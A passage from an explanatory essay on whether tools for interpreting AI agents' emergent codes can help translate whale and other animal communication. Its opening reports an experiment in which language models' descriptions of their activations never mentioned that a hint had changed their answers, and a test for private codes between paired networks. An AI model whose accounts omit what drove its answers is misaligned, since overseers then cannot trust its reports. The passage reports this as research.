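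This test can't show whether the missing detail was absent from the activation or lost in the description, but a second experiment could. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also ran every question without the hint to see when the hint had changed the answer. A simple classifier reading the activations could separate those cases from ones where the hint made no difference, scoring 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model and the questions, where 0.5 is guessing. None of the more than 1,000 descriptions mentioned a hint, so they left out information that the activations contained.

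To test whether the paired networks had developed a private code, Denamganaï also had each pair's reconstructor read the other pair's descriptions. On Qwen's descriptions, the outsider did as well as the partner. On Gemma's, the partner gained 12 percentage points more, but the advantage reversed when the true accounts were reworded, which Denamganaï could not explain. Both pairs did badly, so private codes don't account for the poor results.

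Anyone who builds a whale translator could borrow the shuffled-evidence baseline. If the translator's English output helps a judge identify what the whales were doing, the researchers should repeat the test with the translation of a different exchange. Only the difference between the judge's two scores is evidence about the translation.

### The argument for using the same tools

Gašper Beguš makes the case for shared tools mainly by example. The system that pointed his team to the sound of coda clicks works much like a referential game. The generator acts as the speaker, and another network acts as the listener by recovering the generator's five bits. The system had therefore invented its own code, and the team learned about whales by decoding it. The method had already worked on human speech. The procedure does not depend on whether the recordings come from a person, a whale or a machine,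 which is the best argument for trying it on all three.

Agents are also far better experimental subjects than whales. A researcher can collect a million messages overnight and knows exactly what the speaker saw each time. Lowe and colleagues could replay a single moment with every possible message, whereas Sayigh's team would need hundreds of playbacks to test its dolphin whistles properly. Chaabouni and colleagues could penalize long messages and train the agents again, but nobody can make breath less scarce for sperm whales and rerun their evolution. Denamganaï could run a model with and without the hint to find out what had caused its answer.

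This makes agents useful for finding faulty methods. Researchers could test Berthet's checklist for compositionality the same way, on agents whose combinations they know to be compositional or idiomatic. A method that finds "announcements" in the messages that agents ignored in Lowe and colleagues' experiments needs fixing before anyone applies it to codas.

Full access to the agents does not guarantee that researchers will understand their code, though. Bouchacourt and Baroni could inspect every number in both of their agents, but they concluded only that the symbols depended on "inscrutable low-level relational properties" of the images.

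### The argument against

The main objection is that success with agents may not carry over to animals, because the two are strange to us in different ways. Vervets are vulnerable to eagles, as our ancestors were, so when a vervet looks up at an alarm call, people can guess what the call is about, even if they can't tell whether it means "eagle" or "look up". The agents in a referential game have no hunger, predators or young. Their only goal is to win, which they can do by comparing random numbers. Shared biology gives field biologists a short list of likely meanings before they hear a call. It can also mislead them, because nobody knows what it is like to find squid by echolocation, as sperm whales do.

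In another respect, many agents are closer to people than whales are. Levy and colleagues' agents used vision networks already trained on photographs that people had sorted into categories, and language models learn from human text. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people and language models playing referential games together formed more human-like conventions than models playing only with each other. A translator that works on such agents may be relying on a human influence that sperm whales lack.

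Animal codes are also more stable than the codes agents invent from one training run to the next. Sperm whale clans keep their dialects, and dolphins their signature whistles, long enough for researchers to combine decades of recordings. Levy and colleagues trained agents several times on the same game, changing only the random starting point. How well a message about a given photograph translated in one run was almost unrelated to how well it translated in another. The codes may still have had something in common, but this result means a dictionary for one run would probably be useless for the next. Unlike any animal, though, a trained agent keeps its code exactly unless someone retrains it.

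Some of that instability may come from using only two agents, since each has to be understood only by the other. Toquebiau and colleagues trained whole populations in which every agent both speaks and listens, and no agent has access to another's internals. Listeners also learn to imitate the speakers they hear. The populations settled on shared symbols, and the more widely the agents shared a code, the easier it was to learn. The researchers measured sharing as the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene. Yovel wanted the same kind of evidence before calling an elephant's rumble a name, and the elephants' calls did not provide it.

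If a method fails on agents, where researchers know the right answer, they therefore have good reason to distrust it on whales. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may have worked because the agents were looking at photographs of skateboarders and the translator had been trained on thousands of captions about skateboarding. To test for this, researchers could take agents that communicate successfully about random numbers, as Bouchacourt and Baroni's did, and give their messages to a translator trained on English captions. Those messages have no correct caption, so if the translator still produced fluent sentences about giraffes and tennis, its fluency on whale codas would be very little evidence that the translations were correct.
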